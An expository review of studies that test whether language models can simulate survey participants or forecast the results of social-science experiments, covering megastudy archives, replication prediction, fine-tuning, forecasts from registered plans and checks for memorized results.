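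Megastudies test many treatments at once, usually for the same outcome. Twenty text messages that encourage vaccination will probably have more similar effects than twenty experiments on unrelated topics. In a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects than in the main archive, though about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. Part of GPT-4's success in the main archive may therefore come from distinguishing experiments with large effects from those with small ones, which is easier than choosing the best of several similar messages.

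Predictions from prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download, also correlated highly with the results. This makes the finding easier to check, since a company can change or retire a model like GPT-4 without notice.

All of the archive's participants were Americans answering surveys, and Bickley reports some differences in accuracy that favored white and Republican samples. The archive doesn't test whether a simulation can predict how people behave in a laboratory or what they do a month later.

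### Why unreported effects make a better test

Ashokkumar and colleagues calculated the effects from the experiments' raw data, so the archive includes effects that the original researchers never reported. Journals did not select which effects were included.

As a result, the archive contains many nonsignificant results. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalyzed 156 comparisons that the original researchers had made hypotheses about, and found no significant difference between the groups in 93 of them (60%). By contrast, 94% of the political science abstracts that Briggs and colleagues counted included a significant result.

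Testing a model against published papers could also hide the bias that the test should detect. A model that repeated the papers' inflated effect sizes would look accurate, while one that correctly discounted them would seem to predict effects that were much too small. Testing against an unfiltered archive would show that the first model's predictions were too large and the second's were about right.

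Some selection remains in the archive. Researchers chose which questions to study, and because a national survey experiment is expensive, they probably dropped their worst ideas before running one. This affects which treatments are in the archive but doesn't inflate the measured effect of each one.

### Accurate rankings and inflated sizes

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects in the archive. The 2024 draft found that GPT-4's predictions had to be multiplied by 0.56 to match the real effects, so a predicted difference of 10 percentage points corresponded to a real one of about 5.6. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation, so the predictions could rank effects well and still be almost twice as large as the real effects. A later section considers whether the overestimation comes from a biased literature or from the simulation itself.

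A model whose estimates were all exactly double the true effects would be no more accurate, on average, than a guess that every treatment has no effect. If a treatment raises support for a policy by 4 points, for example, predictions of 8 points and zero are both off by 4.

Shao and colleagues made this comparison for the 156 hypothesized effects, where GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.81. They counted a prediction as equivalent to the human result if a statistical test could rule out a difference of 0.20 SD or more. A prediction passes if the size of its error plus 1.645 times the error's standard error is below 0.20. If a survey finds an effect of 0.05 SD with a standard error of 0.04, a prediction of zero can be tested with the human data alone, without running a simulation. It is off by 0.05, and 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.04 is about 0.12, so it passes.

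| Prediction | Equivalent to the human result, out of 156 | Reduction in mean squared error, compared with predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for every effect | 72 | – |
| GPT-4's original predictions | 58 | 10% |
| GPT-4's predictions, rescaled | 76 | 66% |

Predicting zero for every effect passed the equivalence test more often than GPT-4's original predictions did. GPT-4's predictions passed for 58 effects, and zero also passed for 42 of them. Shao and colleagues rescaled each study's predictions by a factor estimated from the other studies, which removed most of the excess error. Together, the two error reductions imply a scaling factor of about 0.52 for these effects, close to the draft's 0.56.

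GPT-4 also passed the test for 16 effects where a prediction of zero failed. A simulation that didn't respond to the treatments, but had the same random noise as GPT-4's predictions, would have passed for only 1.58 such effects on average. GPT-4's predictions therefore contained real information about which treatments work, although the raw numbers expressed it poorly.

The inflation may differ in newer models. Shao and colleagues ran a pre-registered test of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, on two experiments about climate change. In one, 4,003 Americans learned that 79% of their fellow Americans think people in the United States should try to fight global warming. In the other, 3,361 people in 11 countries who believed in climate change learned how common that belief was in their own country. The outcomes included whether participants intended to discuss climate change or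 speak out publicly.

The team found no sign that Sonnet overestimated the effects on intentions, and could rule out an average overestimate above 0.08 SD. Sonnet passed three of the four planned equivalence tests, but the human effects were small enough that a prediction of zero would have passed all four.

Sonnet's simulated participants also hardly changed their beliefs about what other people think, which the treatment was supposed to correct. These beliefs moved by 0.065 SD, compared with 0.351 SD for real people. Multiplying that prediction by 0.56 would have made it worse, because it was already too small. Sonnet did reproduce the tendency for the new information to raise participants' estimates of public concern more when they had underestimated it more before the experiment, which a prediction of zero misses.

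The two experiments suggest that the factor of 0.56 is specific to GPT-4 on one set of surveys, and that researchers would have to estimate a new factor for each model and type of outcome. Two experiments are too few to establish how newer models behave in general.

### Reproducing published findings

Other researchers have compared simulations with published results, which are much easier to collect than raw data. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication and Prediction of Media Effects* (Yeykelis et al., 2024) simulated the participants in recent marketing studies with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The simulations reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 6 of 22 interactions (27%).

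Interactions are harder to simulate because they are differences between differences. Suppose an advertisement raises interest in a product by 8 points among young people and 3 points among older people. The interaction is 5 points, and an error in either estimate can hide it.

The interactions missing from the simulated results might also have been false. In the studies that Altmejd and colleagues collected, interactions replicated much less often than other findings. A simulation that failed to reproduce most published interactions could therefore be correct, but Yeykelis and colleagues' comparison would count each failure as a mistake.

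Agreement with published findings is equally ambiguous. If 55 of 100 published findings would replicate and a simulation reproduces 76 of the 100, it might have reproduced all 55 sound findings and 21 of the false ones, or only 31 sound findings and all 45 false ones. The agreement rate is 76% either way, but in the second case the simulation would be worse than useless for deciding which findings to trust.

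A simulation's results for null findings are more informative than its results for positive ones, because they show whether it can predict the absence of an effect. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI replace human subjects?*, used GPT-4 to simulate 154 experiments from leading journals. It reproduced 76% of main effects and 47% of interactions. But when the original study reported a null result, GPT-4's simulation produced a significant one 71.6% of the time.

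Their latest version, published in 2025, covers 156 experiments and two additional models. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) gives the new ranges as 73% to 81% for main effects and 46% to 63% for interactions. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that up to 83% of the effects that were null in humans came out significant in the simulations.

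In the 2024 version, GPT-4 simulations produced a matching significant result for 76% of the main effects that were significant in the human studies, and a significant result in either direction for 71.6% of those that were not. Even if every simulation in the first group had been significant, significant results would have been only 1.4 times as common there as in the second. A significant simulated result is therefore almost no evidence that a human experiment would find an effect.

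The simulations predicted the direction of effects better than chance. A simulation that always produced significant results but guessed their direction would match about half of the published main effects, whereas the actual simulations matched 76%. The models tested on BrainBench also did well at choosing between two positive results.

Some of the original studies with null results may have been too small to detect real effects, and a simulation with little random variation could be revealing them. But publication bias makes this less likely to explain every case, because a simulation that detects minute differences will find some almost everywhere. To judge whether a treatment is worth testing, a researcher would need to look at the size of the simulated effect and ignore its p-value.

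### Using simulations to choose what to replicate

Ashokkumar and colleagues also used their archives to assess whether simulations can identify effects that need replication. If a paper reports a large effect and a simulation with a good track record predicts almost none, the effect is a good candidate for replication.

The door experiment shows how much a simulation could change the estimate. The paper's effect of 0.67 SD has a standard error of about 0.32 SD. Suppose a simulation predicts 0.10 SD, and such predictions are typically off by 0.15 SD after being multiplied by 0.56. The adjusted prediction is then about 0.06 SD. Weighting it and the paper's effect by one divided by their squared errors gives a combined estimate of about 0.17 SD. If the simulation had predicted 0.80 SD, the combined estimate would be 0.49 SD.

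The first case is a good candidate for replication. A new experiment would need about 540 people per group to have 80% power to detect the estimated effect of 0.17 SD. This calculation doesn't adjust the paper's number for selection, and doing so would lower the estimate further.

To test this, researchers need studies that someone has repeated. Two teams used Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated 28 psychology studies, mostly with much larger samples than the originals.

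Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, simulated 14 of these studies with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. They could analyze only eight. In the other six, the model gave the same answer nearly every time, as if a question about politics or morality had one correct answer, so there was too little variation to calculate an effect size. Changing the demographic profile didn't help in the case they examined.

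The simulation matched the Many Labs 2 result in three of the eight studies that worked (37.5%). Some of the answers depended on trivial details of the prompt. GPT-3.5 described itself as politically conservative in 99.6% of runs, but as liberal in 99.3% when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

### The 14 studies and the F1 score

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, used 14 text-based studies from Many Labs 2, 9 of which had replicated. They simulated the participants with GPT-4o and three small open-weight models, Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Mistral. Each model gave 1,000 answers for each version of an experiment. They counted a significant simulated effect in the original direction as a forecast that the study would replicate.

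They reported success with F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Here precision is the share of studies forecast to replicate that did replicate, and recall is the share of replicable studies that the forecasts identified. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Mistral achieved the headline result, an F1 of 0.77, on the 11 studies for which it gave usable answers. Its precision and recall imply these counts:

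| | Replicated with people | Failed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation reproduced the finding | 5 | 1 |
| Simulation did not reproduce it | 2 | 3 |

Precision is 5 out of 6 and recall is 5 out of 7, which gives an F1 of 0.77. Forecasting that all 11 studies would replicate would have scored slightly higher, at 0.78, with a precision of 7 out of 11 and perfect recall. Forecasting that every study would replicate also scores 0.78 on the full set of 14. F1 doesn't count correct forecasts of failure, so a forecaster can score well without ever forecasting one.

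The simulation looks a little better by other measures. It classified 8 of the 11 studies correctly, one more than the constant forecast. It identified three of the four failures but wrongly predicted failure for two studies that replicated. If failures are the class of interest, as Saynova and colleagues say they are, its F1 is 0.67, compared with zero for the constant forecast.

Still, this was the best of 15 combinations of model and settings, leaving aside two that scored 0.80 on only five studies. The same model scored 0.36 at another setting. With so few studies and so many combinations, chance could easily produce one result this good.

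Several combinations had perfect precision, meaning that every finding they predicted would replicate did so. This is less impressive because they predicted so few replications. At one setting, Llama correctly predicted four replications and missed four others among 11 studies. Picking four of those studies at random would give about a 21% chance of choosing only ones that replicated. The team also counted a simulation with no variation in its answers as a prediction of failure, so a model that always gave the same answer would never wrongly predict that a finding would replicate.

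The results depended on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At low temperatures, the answers varied so little that some standardized effects became very large, up to 21.6 SD, whereas no effect in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2 SD. At high temperatures, models often gave unusable answers. Changing the temperature could also reverse a result. When GPT-4o simulated a study on tempting fate, the effect was significant in one direction at a temperature of 0.5 and in the other at 1.0.

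GPT-4o's simulated participants failed to reproduce a famous 1981 result at any of the three temperatures. In that experiment, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people were more willing to travel 20 minutes to save a fixed amount on a cheap item than on an expensive one. The finding replicated in Many Labs 2 with 7,228 participants, and GPT-4o's training data almost certainly included accounts of it. Almost all of the simulated participants must have given the same answer in both conditions, because the test was far from significant even with 1,000 answers each.

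A model can have read about a finding without its simulated participants reproducing it. This makes recall a less likely explanation for successful simulations but doesn't rule it out. All of the Many Labs 2 results were public years before developers trained these models, and there are too few studies to tell whether the successes come from recall.

### Models trained on people's answers

If chat models make poor participants, training them further on real responses, known as fine-tuning, might improve them. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and fine-tuned models on them. In studies outside the training data, their strongest model's predictions were 36% closer to the real distributions of answers than those of the model it was fine-tuned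 from.

That is a substantial improvement, but a model can match a distribution closely and still fail to predict a treatment effect. Suppose 60% of people support a policy in the control group and 64% do after reading an argument for it. A model that predicts 62% in both groups is off by only 2 points in each but misses the entire effect. If it instead predicted 40% and 44%, it would be off by 20 points in each group but exactly right about the 4-point effect.

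Fine-tuning can also teach patterns that have little to do with the experiment. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, predicted human behavior with up to 64% accuracy in a 2025 *Nature* study. A later study, covered in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, suggests that Centaur had largely memorized patterns in its training data. Such a model could predict behavior accurately on familiar tasks but fail when an experimenter changes the instructions.

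Training a model to be a chatbot seems to make it worse at simulating people. Binz and colleagues found that models trained only to predict text were better at predicting people's answers than versions trained further as assistants (described in The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*). This held at every size in all three model families they tested, and the decline was greatest for models trained to reason step by step.

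This makes sense if assistant training rewards a model for giving the best answer to a question, because people often don't give the best answer and they disagree with each other. Such a reward could also explain why Park and colleagues found so little variation in GPT-3.5's replies, and why GPT-4o's simulated shoppers were more consistent than real ones. But Binz and colleagues scored the probability that models gave to individual answers, and again, a better score doesn't necessarily mean better estimates of treatment effects. GPT-4 had been through assistant training too, and it ranked the effects in the 70 survey experiments well.

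### Whether the models have to think like people

Critics object that language models don't simulate human psychology. Bickley argues that a system can predict responses without understanding behavior, and cites Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's warning that AI can create "illusions of understanding". Models that keep giving the same answer, or whose political answers change when the order of the options is reversed, don't resemble a population of people.

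An estimate of an average effect can be right even if every simulated participant's answer is wrong, as long as the errors are about the same in both conditions and cancel out. Saynova and colleagues say they do not assume that a model's answers have the same distribution as people's. They suggest only that the associations a model has learned may be strong or weak in roughly the same places. Gupta's *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Science News, 2026) reports that digital twins, which are simulations of particular individuals, do not yet reproduce those individuals' views. That is a serious problem for finding out what one person thinks, but much less of one for ranking 20 public health messages.

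How the model produces its answers matters more when the experiment is unusual. A simulated participant's answers may partly reflect what the experimenter seems to expect. A prompt that describes locked doors and then asks about generosity hints at the hypothesis, and the model might produce the expected difference. Such a model would predict results well when the hypothesis is true and badly when it is plausible but false. Cui, Li and Zhou's simulations produced significant effects for a large share of the experiments that had null results, as one would expect from such a model, though other explanations also fit.

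A track record on old experiments therefore can't guarantee accuracy on a new one. In *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post about their paper, Hullman criticizes researchers who reproduce some human results and then argue that models can approximate people more broadly in the same field. Her objection applies less to Ashokkumar and colleagues, who use simulations as forecasts, since nobody has to treat a forecast as data. It applies strongly when a company or campaign runs only the simulation and reports the answers as public opinion.

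Defenders of the method mostly reply that it is young. Jacy Anthis, a researcher interviewed for Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* in July 2025, thought another year of work could bring substantial improvements. The 2026 results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 only partly support this. Sonnet avoided GPT-4's overestimation, but its simulated participants responded too little to a fact that clearly changed real people's beliefs.

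A more modest proposal is to keep some human participants and combine their data with the model's predictions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* calls this statistical calibration, and *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* also favors using predictions to supplement human data. Suppose a model predicts a 10-point effect for a large simulated sample, but researchers find in a small group of real participants that it overestimates the effect by 5 points. They subtract the 5 points and report a 5-point effect.

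With the correction, researchers don't have to trust the model, but the gain in precision depends on how well its predictions correlate with individual answers. At a correlation of 0.3, a study with 200 real participants and a very large simulated sample is about as precise as an ordinary study with 220 participants. At 0.5, it is about as precise as one with 267.

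## Forecasting results from study plans

Researchers can give a language model the plan of a study, without any results, and ask what effect the study will find. This is more direct than simulating many participants to estimate an average. The forecast usually consists of an expected effect and a range that should contain the result with a stated probability.

Suppose researchers plan to repeat the door experiment with 400 students in each group. A model might forecast that locked doors will reduce giving by 0.04 SD, with an 80% range from a reduction of 0.18 SD to an increase of 0.10 SD. The range has to cover both the model's uncertainty about the true effect and chance variation in the sample, which typically moves the estimate by about 0.07 SD with groups of this size.

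A direct forecast can use details that no participant would know, such as the length of the follow-up, and it works for experiments that can't be turned into a questionnaire. But as noted earlier, the model may just give the kind of number papers usually contain.

### One large study and 276 published ones

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, ran an early test by asking GPT-4 to predict 24 effects from a single unpublished experiment on anger at work. Participants, 7,665 people from 23 countries, saw a professional react to an incident with or without anger, then rated the professional on six traits, such as competence and warmth. There is one effect for each combination of trait, professional's gender and rater's gender.

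The team gave GPT-4 the same prompt 50 times and averaged its answers. The averages correlated with the real effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the average forecasts of 119 researchers and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 could not have memorized the results because they were unpublished. The people who wrote the prompt knew the results, so they committed to a single prompt to limit their influence on the forecasts.

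The 24 effects amount to far fewer than 24 separate tests, because gender mattered little. The correlation therefore mostly reflects differences between the six traits, and most people could guess that an angry colleague seems more out of control and less warm. Lippert and colleagues also collected forecasts from a university subject pool, mostly students. Individually, these participants were much less accurate than the researchers, but before they had any help, their average forecasts correlated with the results at 0.92 in one group and 0.84 in the other. Their averages were much less accurate about the sizes of the effects, which makes GPT-4's size estimates more impressive than its correlation. The mean squared errors were 0.13 and 0.17 for the two groups' averaged forecasts, 0.03 for GPT-4 and 0.02 for the researchers.

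In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) ran a broader test on field experiments, which try out a treatment in people's ordinary surroundings. They took 1,261 conclusions from 276 economics papers published between 2000 and 2024. For each conclusion, such as "receiving housing vouchers reduces quarterly employment rates", a model from Anthropic wrote a reversed version and a version in which the two variables were unrelated. GPT-4o then read a description of the experiment and picked the correct conclusion from the three 78% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

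The models made 20 attempts at each conclusion. They were right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, so a consistent answer is not necessarily correct.

Chen and colleagues attribute some of the failures to complex social issues, including ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but their own analysis supports this only weakly. With the simpler of two prompts, GPT-4o was more accurate on conclusions about ethnicity when the conclusions had a positive tone. With the prompt that reached 78%, topic and tone together explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy, and this effect was not statistically significant.

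Published studies make a weaker test than unpublished ones, partly because the model may have read them. Accuracy was highest for papers from 2024, after GPT-4o's training cutoff of October 2023, which is some evidence against memorization. But economists often circulate working papers years before journal publication, so the model may have seen earlier versions. As with BrainBench, the descriptions also came from finished papers, whose authors already knew the results, and the published result counted as the correct answer.

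### Registered plans and later results

Vivalt avoided most of these problems by starting from registered plans and scoring the forecasts against results that first became public in 2026. Nearly all the plans came from the American Economic Association's registry of randomized trials, and the rest from the Open Science Framework.

Claude Opus 5 wrote questions from each plan, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. Neither model had the resulting paper. One question was by how many percentage points several pricing treatments, taken together, would change the probability that a visitor to a shop bought something. The 39 plans yielded 14,103 questions.

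A separate process extracted results from the papers and matched each one to at most one question. This produced 5,307 pairs, of which 3,171 could be converted to standard deviations. Vivalt then dropped results that were not treatment effects, such as comparisons of the groups at the start of the study, and pairs where the paper had answered a materially different question. The reviewers judged the matches without seeing the forecasts. After these and a few smaller exclusions, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained.

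Six models received the plans and questions, without internet access, and gave an expected effect and the 10th and 90th percentiles. Each model was tested only on papers released after its training cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, the newest, the cutoff was 30 April 2026, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. Vivalt also excluded any paper with findings that had become public earlier, for example in a seminar abstract or slides.

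All six models can be compared on those 21 papers. The table gives their mean squared errors in squared standard deviations. The main analysis averages the errors within each paper, then weights all papers equally.

| Forecaster | Papers weighted equally | Questions weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for every effect | 0.040 | 0.026 |
| Mean effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.024 |
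| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 | 0.018 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.018 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.018 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.016 |

Astra's error was 47% lower than the error from always predicting zero, or 36% lower if every question counts equally. On the second measure, the oldest model, GPT-5.1, was barely better than always predicting zero. The differences among the other five models are too small to rank them. Rerunning the same prompts on papers released from February onwards changed Fable 5's error from 0.032 to 0.030, a larger difference than the one between Astra and Opus 4.6.

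These figures understate the models' skill, because reported effects contain sampling noise that nobody can predict. Among the 538 questions for which Vivalt could recover a standard error, noise accounted for about 0.009 of the mean squared error. With that noise subtracted, Astra's error was 0.015, which is 62% lower than the error of 0.038 from predicting zero.

Vivalt also compared the models with a more demanding baseline that predicts each study from earlier studies of the same kind of treatment and outcome. In an older collection of development studies, this baseline had a mean squared error of 0.095. The effects in that collection were larger, and after Vivalt rescaled them to match the 21 new papers, the error fell to 0.035. That is still higher than Astra's 0.021, but with so few papers the difference was not statistically significant (p = .12).

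### A few papers with large errors

Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, but its root mean squared error was about 0.15 SD. The second figure is much larger because squaring gives large misses more weight. One forecast that is off by 0.5 SD adds as much to the total squared error as 100 forecasts that are off by 0.05 SD.

Vivalt's breakdown by paper shows that a few papers account for much of the error. When one paper at a time is left out, Astra's mean squared error ranges from 0.018 to 0.022. The lower figure implies that the worst paper had an error of about 0.09 and contributed roughly a fifth of the total.

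A few papers can also exaggerate a model's advantage over a baseline if the baseline does badly on them. On all 36 papers, GPT-5.5's error was 62% lower than the error from always predicting zero. Without the four papers released in January, it was 39% lower. The effects in those four papers were evidently large, since predicting zero gave an average error of about 0.34 on them, while GPT-5.5's was about 0.03. Leaked results probably don't explain GPT-5.5's low error, because GPT-5.1, which has a training cutoff in September 2024, did nearly as well on the same papers.

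### Slopes and ranges

If forecasts have the right scale, a treatment with a forecast 0.20 SD higher than another's should have a reported effect about 0.20 SD higher on average. Vivalt checked this by fitting a straight line that predicts reported effects from forecasts. On the 21 newest papers, the line's slope was 0.86 for Opus 4.8 and Astra and 0.90 for Fable 5, so a forecast 0.20 SD higher went with a reported effect about 0.17 to 0.18 SD higher on average.

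The differences between forecasts were slightly too large, though much closer to the right scale than those in GPT-4's simulations, which had to be multiplied by 0.56. Most of Astra's error comes from misjudging particular effects rather than exaggerating all of them, so correcting the slope would hardly improve the forecasts. The correction would change a forecast of 0.20 SD by less than 0.03 SD, whereas Astra's typical error is about 0.13 SD when questions are weighted equally.

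This calculation gives every question equal weight, so the slopes depend heavily on two papers. A study of newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and one of admissions to nursing homes supplied 594 of the 862 questions. Both plans included findings from pilot studies. The nursing home plan gave racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points for the pilot's three outcomes, which a model could have used for its forecasts. Removing every paper with pilot findings left Astra's advantage over zero about the same (0.023 against 0.044), but the slope could be quite different without them.

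The models' 80% ranges were also close to calibrated. They contained the result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time for five of the models, and 65.3% of the time for GPT-5.1. Coverage alone is a weak test, because someone who gave the same range for every question could reach 80% by choosing the right width. The models' wider ranges also went with larger errors, which is more informative. But this doesn't require much insight into the treatments, since a model can work out some of the width from the planned sample size. Chance typically moves an estimate by 0.14 SD with 200 participants in two equal groups, but by only 0.014 SD with 20,000.

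Language models' ranges are not always well calibrated. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, asked models to predict the results of clinical trials from their registered protocols. The 90% ranges of the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, contained the result only 70% of the time. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied human forecasts for 100 research projects and found that more confident forecasters were less accurate. The average human forecast predicted the results quite well, although people overestimated effects on average. Vivalt's newer study has no human forecasts for the same questions, so it can't show whether the models beat experts.

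Studies with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast, though the strength of this relationship varied between models. The extra detail may help, or researchers may write more about the kinds of studies that are easy to predict. Sehwag and colleagues provide some direct evidence on whether detail helps, because they tested the physics, chemistry and biology questions described earlier with and without background notes. Notes written by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while notes the models wrote for themselves often lowered it.

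### What registration removes and what it leaves

A registered plan limits selective analysis because a researcher can't turn a failed prediction into a success by switching to a different outcome. If a plan names test scores after one year as the outcome but the paper reports attendance after six months, the result doesn't answer the question, and Vivalt's screening should remove it.

The protection is weaker when researchers write or revise the plan late. The 21 newest papers include a study of an AI tutor whose analysis plan is dated 13 May 2026. That plan contained statistics on how much students had used the tutor, and Vivalt removed the tables before giving the plan to the models. Vivalt acknowledges that some researchers may have revised their plans after seeing results, in which case the plans could describe mainly the analyses that worked.

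Registering a study doesn't guarantee that its results will be reported. Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Publication Bias*, followed up 5,048 hypotheses from 317 studies in the registry that supplied most of Vivalt's papers. Eight to nine years after registration, results were available for an average of 42% of each study's hypotheses. In the American Economic Association's *Registration, Transparency, and Publication* (2025), a set of conference abstracts, Asri, Imai and Leight report that just over 80% of 898 registered field trials had produced some public output; the rest had produced none. Vivalt could score only questions with a public answer, so abandoned studies are missing from the test.

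The missing results could make the models look better than they are. Suppose that for every scored question there is a missing one with a true effect of zero, and that Astra would have forecast 0.10 SD for each of these. Ignoring sampling noise, Astra's error across all the questions would be about 0.016, compared with 0.020 for predicting zero. Its advantage would shrink from 47% to about 22%.

Such an extreme case looks unlikely in economics. About 64% of the results that Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues could find were null, far from the pattern in published abstracts. They also sent some of the researchers a partly completed report to fill in, and the results recovered this way were null about as often as the rest. But these results came from only 27 studies, and more than half were already public but hard to find, so they may not resemble results that nobody has reported.

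The researchers' explanations for missing results are also mixed. About half of the hypotheses with an explanation had no data, and so no result to hide, because the treatment failed, never took place or was not followed by data collection. Another 20% were waiting for analysis, and the researchers thought the sample was too small for 19%. Null results could easily be concentrated in these last two groups.

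### What it takes to beat zero

Most of the effects in Vivalt's sample were small, and a few were large. Predicting zero for every effect is therefore close to correct except for the few large ones, so a model can do better by recognizing which effects will be large.

For example, suppose 90 of 100 treatments have an effect of 0.05 SD and the other 10 have an effect of 0.5 SD. A forecaster who predicts zero for the 90 and 0.3 SD for the 10 has a mean squared error 77% lower than one who predicts zero for all 100. The first forecaster knows nothing about the 90 ordinary treatments except that they don't do much. The median error is 0.05 SD for both forecasters, so a small median error is not evidence of skill either.

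Recognizing large effects is still useful, especially to a government choosing among programs. But a model may be able to do this just from what the study measures. Teaching people a fact usually has a large effect on a test of that fact and a small one on their behavior months later, whatever the fact is. A model that had learned only this pattern would beat a forecast of zero effect, but it could not predict which of two lessons would change behavior more.

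Koyun's study of clinical trials tested for this by hiding the treatment. In 878 comparisons between groups of patients, Sonnet 5 predicted how much the treatment would change the share of patients with a certain outcome. With the full protocol, its squared error was 57% lower than the error from predicting the average effect from earlier trials. With the names and descriptions of the treatments removed, it was still 46% lower. Most of the model's advantage didn't depend on being told which treatment the trial was testing.

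Censoring the protocols did not completely hide the treatment, because the disease and entry requirements give clues. A smaller model given the censored protocols guessed the class of drug correctly 45% of the time and the exact drug 21% of the time. Sonnet 5 clearly used the drug's name when it was included, because its forecasts were worse when Koyun replaced the drug with an unrelated one than when no drug was named. Some of the name's benefit could come from Sonnet 5 remembering results, since none of the trials was recent enough to rule that out.

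The same check would work for economics. Researchers could remove the treatment from Vivalt's plans, keep the outcome, the sample and the length of the follow-up, and see how much of Astra's 47% advantage over zero remains.

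## Tests for remembered results and remembered criticism

Koyun removed the treatments from trial protocols to see how much of a model's accuracy depended on them. Researchers use similar tests to find out whether a model judged a study or remembered something about it. Each test excludes some of the four routes to a correct forecast and leaves others open:

| Test | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
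|---|---|---|
| Use only studies whose results appeared after the training cutoff | Recalling the outcome | Older doubts about the topic, field or authors; cues; plausibility |
| Ask the model to name the study or its outcome | Recalling the outcome, if the model would have answered had it known | Commentary; cues; plausibility |
| Remove the names of authors and journals | Commentary about those names | Commentary about the field; recall, if the content identifies the study; cues; plausibility |
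| Keep the design and statistics but change the materials | Recall of the study and commentary about it | Commentary about the field; cues; plausibility, which may change with the materials |
| Change the p-value or sample size | Relying only on recall or commentary, if the forecast changes | Cues; plausibility, through the effect size that the numbers imply |
| Use a model trained only on text from before a chosen date | Recall and commentary from after that date | Older commentary; cues; plausibility |

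### Studies from before and after the cutoff

If a model gives low forecasts to all priming studies because its training data contains years of arguments about them, its accuracy will be about the same for studies from before and after its training cutoff. Equal accuracy on old and new studies is therefore good evidence that the model isn't recalling outcomes, but it doesn't help show whether the model is repeating commentary.

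This limits what the cutoff checks in earlier sections can show about GPT-4's simulated surveys and Vivalt's forecasts. The problem is probably smaller for Vivalt's forecasts, because few people have written critiques of how pricing affects a single shop.

The results of such tests also depend on which old studies are used. *PreScience* (2026), a test of whether models can forecast the contributions of new papers, compared each model's scores on papers from the months just before and just after its cutoff. GPT-5.2 fell from 5.71 to 5.60, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 5.05 to 5.01, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 4.90 to 5.06. These differences are small, but a paper published just before a cutoff has had little time to spread across the internet, and a model might remember a ten-year-old paper much better.

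The stated cutoff may also be wrong. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) notes that the reported and effective cutoffs of modern models differ, and that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

Sometimes every question is old enough for the model to have seen the answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini about 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro flagged 154 questions as probably leaked because all three models answered them correctly with over 95% confidence. Without those questions, GPT-4o's Brier score worsened from 0.183 to 0.242.

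That filter removes easy questions as well as leaked ones. The site's human forecasters, who made their predictions before the outcomes, had a Brier score of 0.100 on the remaining questions. Their overall score of 0.084 implies a score of about 0.04 on the flagged questions, so people found those easy too. Part of GPT-4o's decline therefore comes from the remaining questions being harder, not from memory.

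Spiro also found that the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If all three models forecast that a study will fail, this is much weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be, because the models may have been trained on the same critics' writing.

### Asking the model what it remembers

A more direct test is to show a model a study and ask the model to identify it. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the instructions and materials of 175 published cognitive science experiments and asked for the paper's title. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the paper for 29 experiments, Gemini 3 Flash for 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 for 5. *CogGym* also tested whether models matched human participants' answers better in experiments the models recognized. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation between how close the recalled title was to the real one and how well the model matched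 people was 0.11, which was not statistically significant.

This suggests that recognition was not the main reason for the match, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. With this many experiments, the result is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.25, and all three models had small positive correlations. A model could also remember an experiment's findings without remembering its title.

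*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) tests whether an AI agent may remember a paper's result. The researchers gave the agent the paper's reference and main claim, without the data, and asked for the effect size. They flagged the study as possibly contaminated if the answer was within 0.05 SD of the published value. Their results on whether agents could reproduce published analyses were largely robust to this check.

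A lucky guess can trigger this kind of flag. If a model's guesses are typically off by 0.3 SD, about 13% will fall within 0.05 SD of the right answer by chance. The test also checks for memory of the original result, which researchers usually give to a model when they ask it to forecast a replication. A test for that task needs to check whether the model remembers the replication's result.

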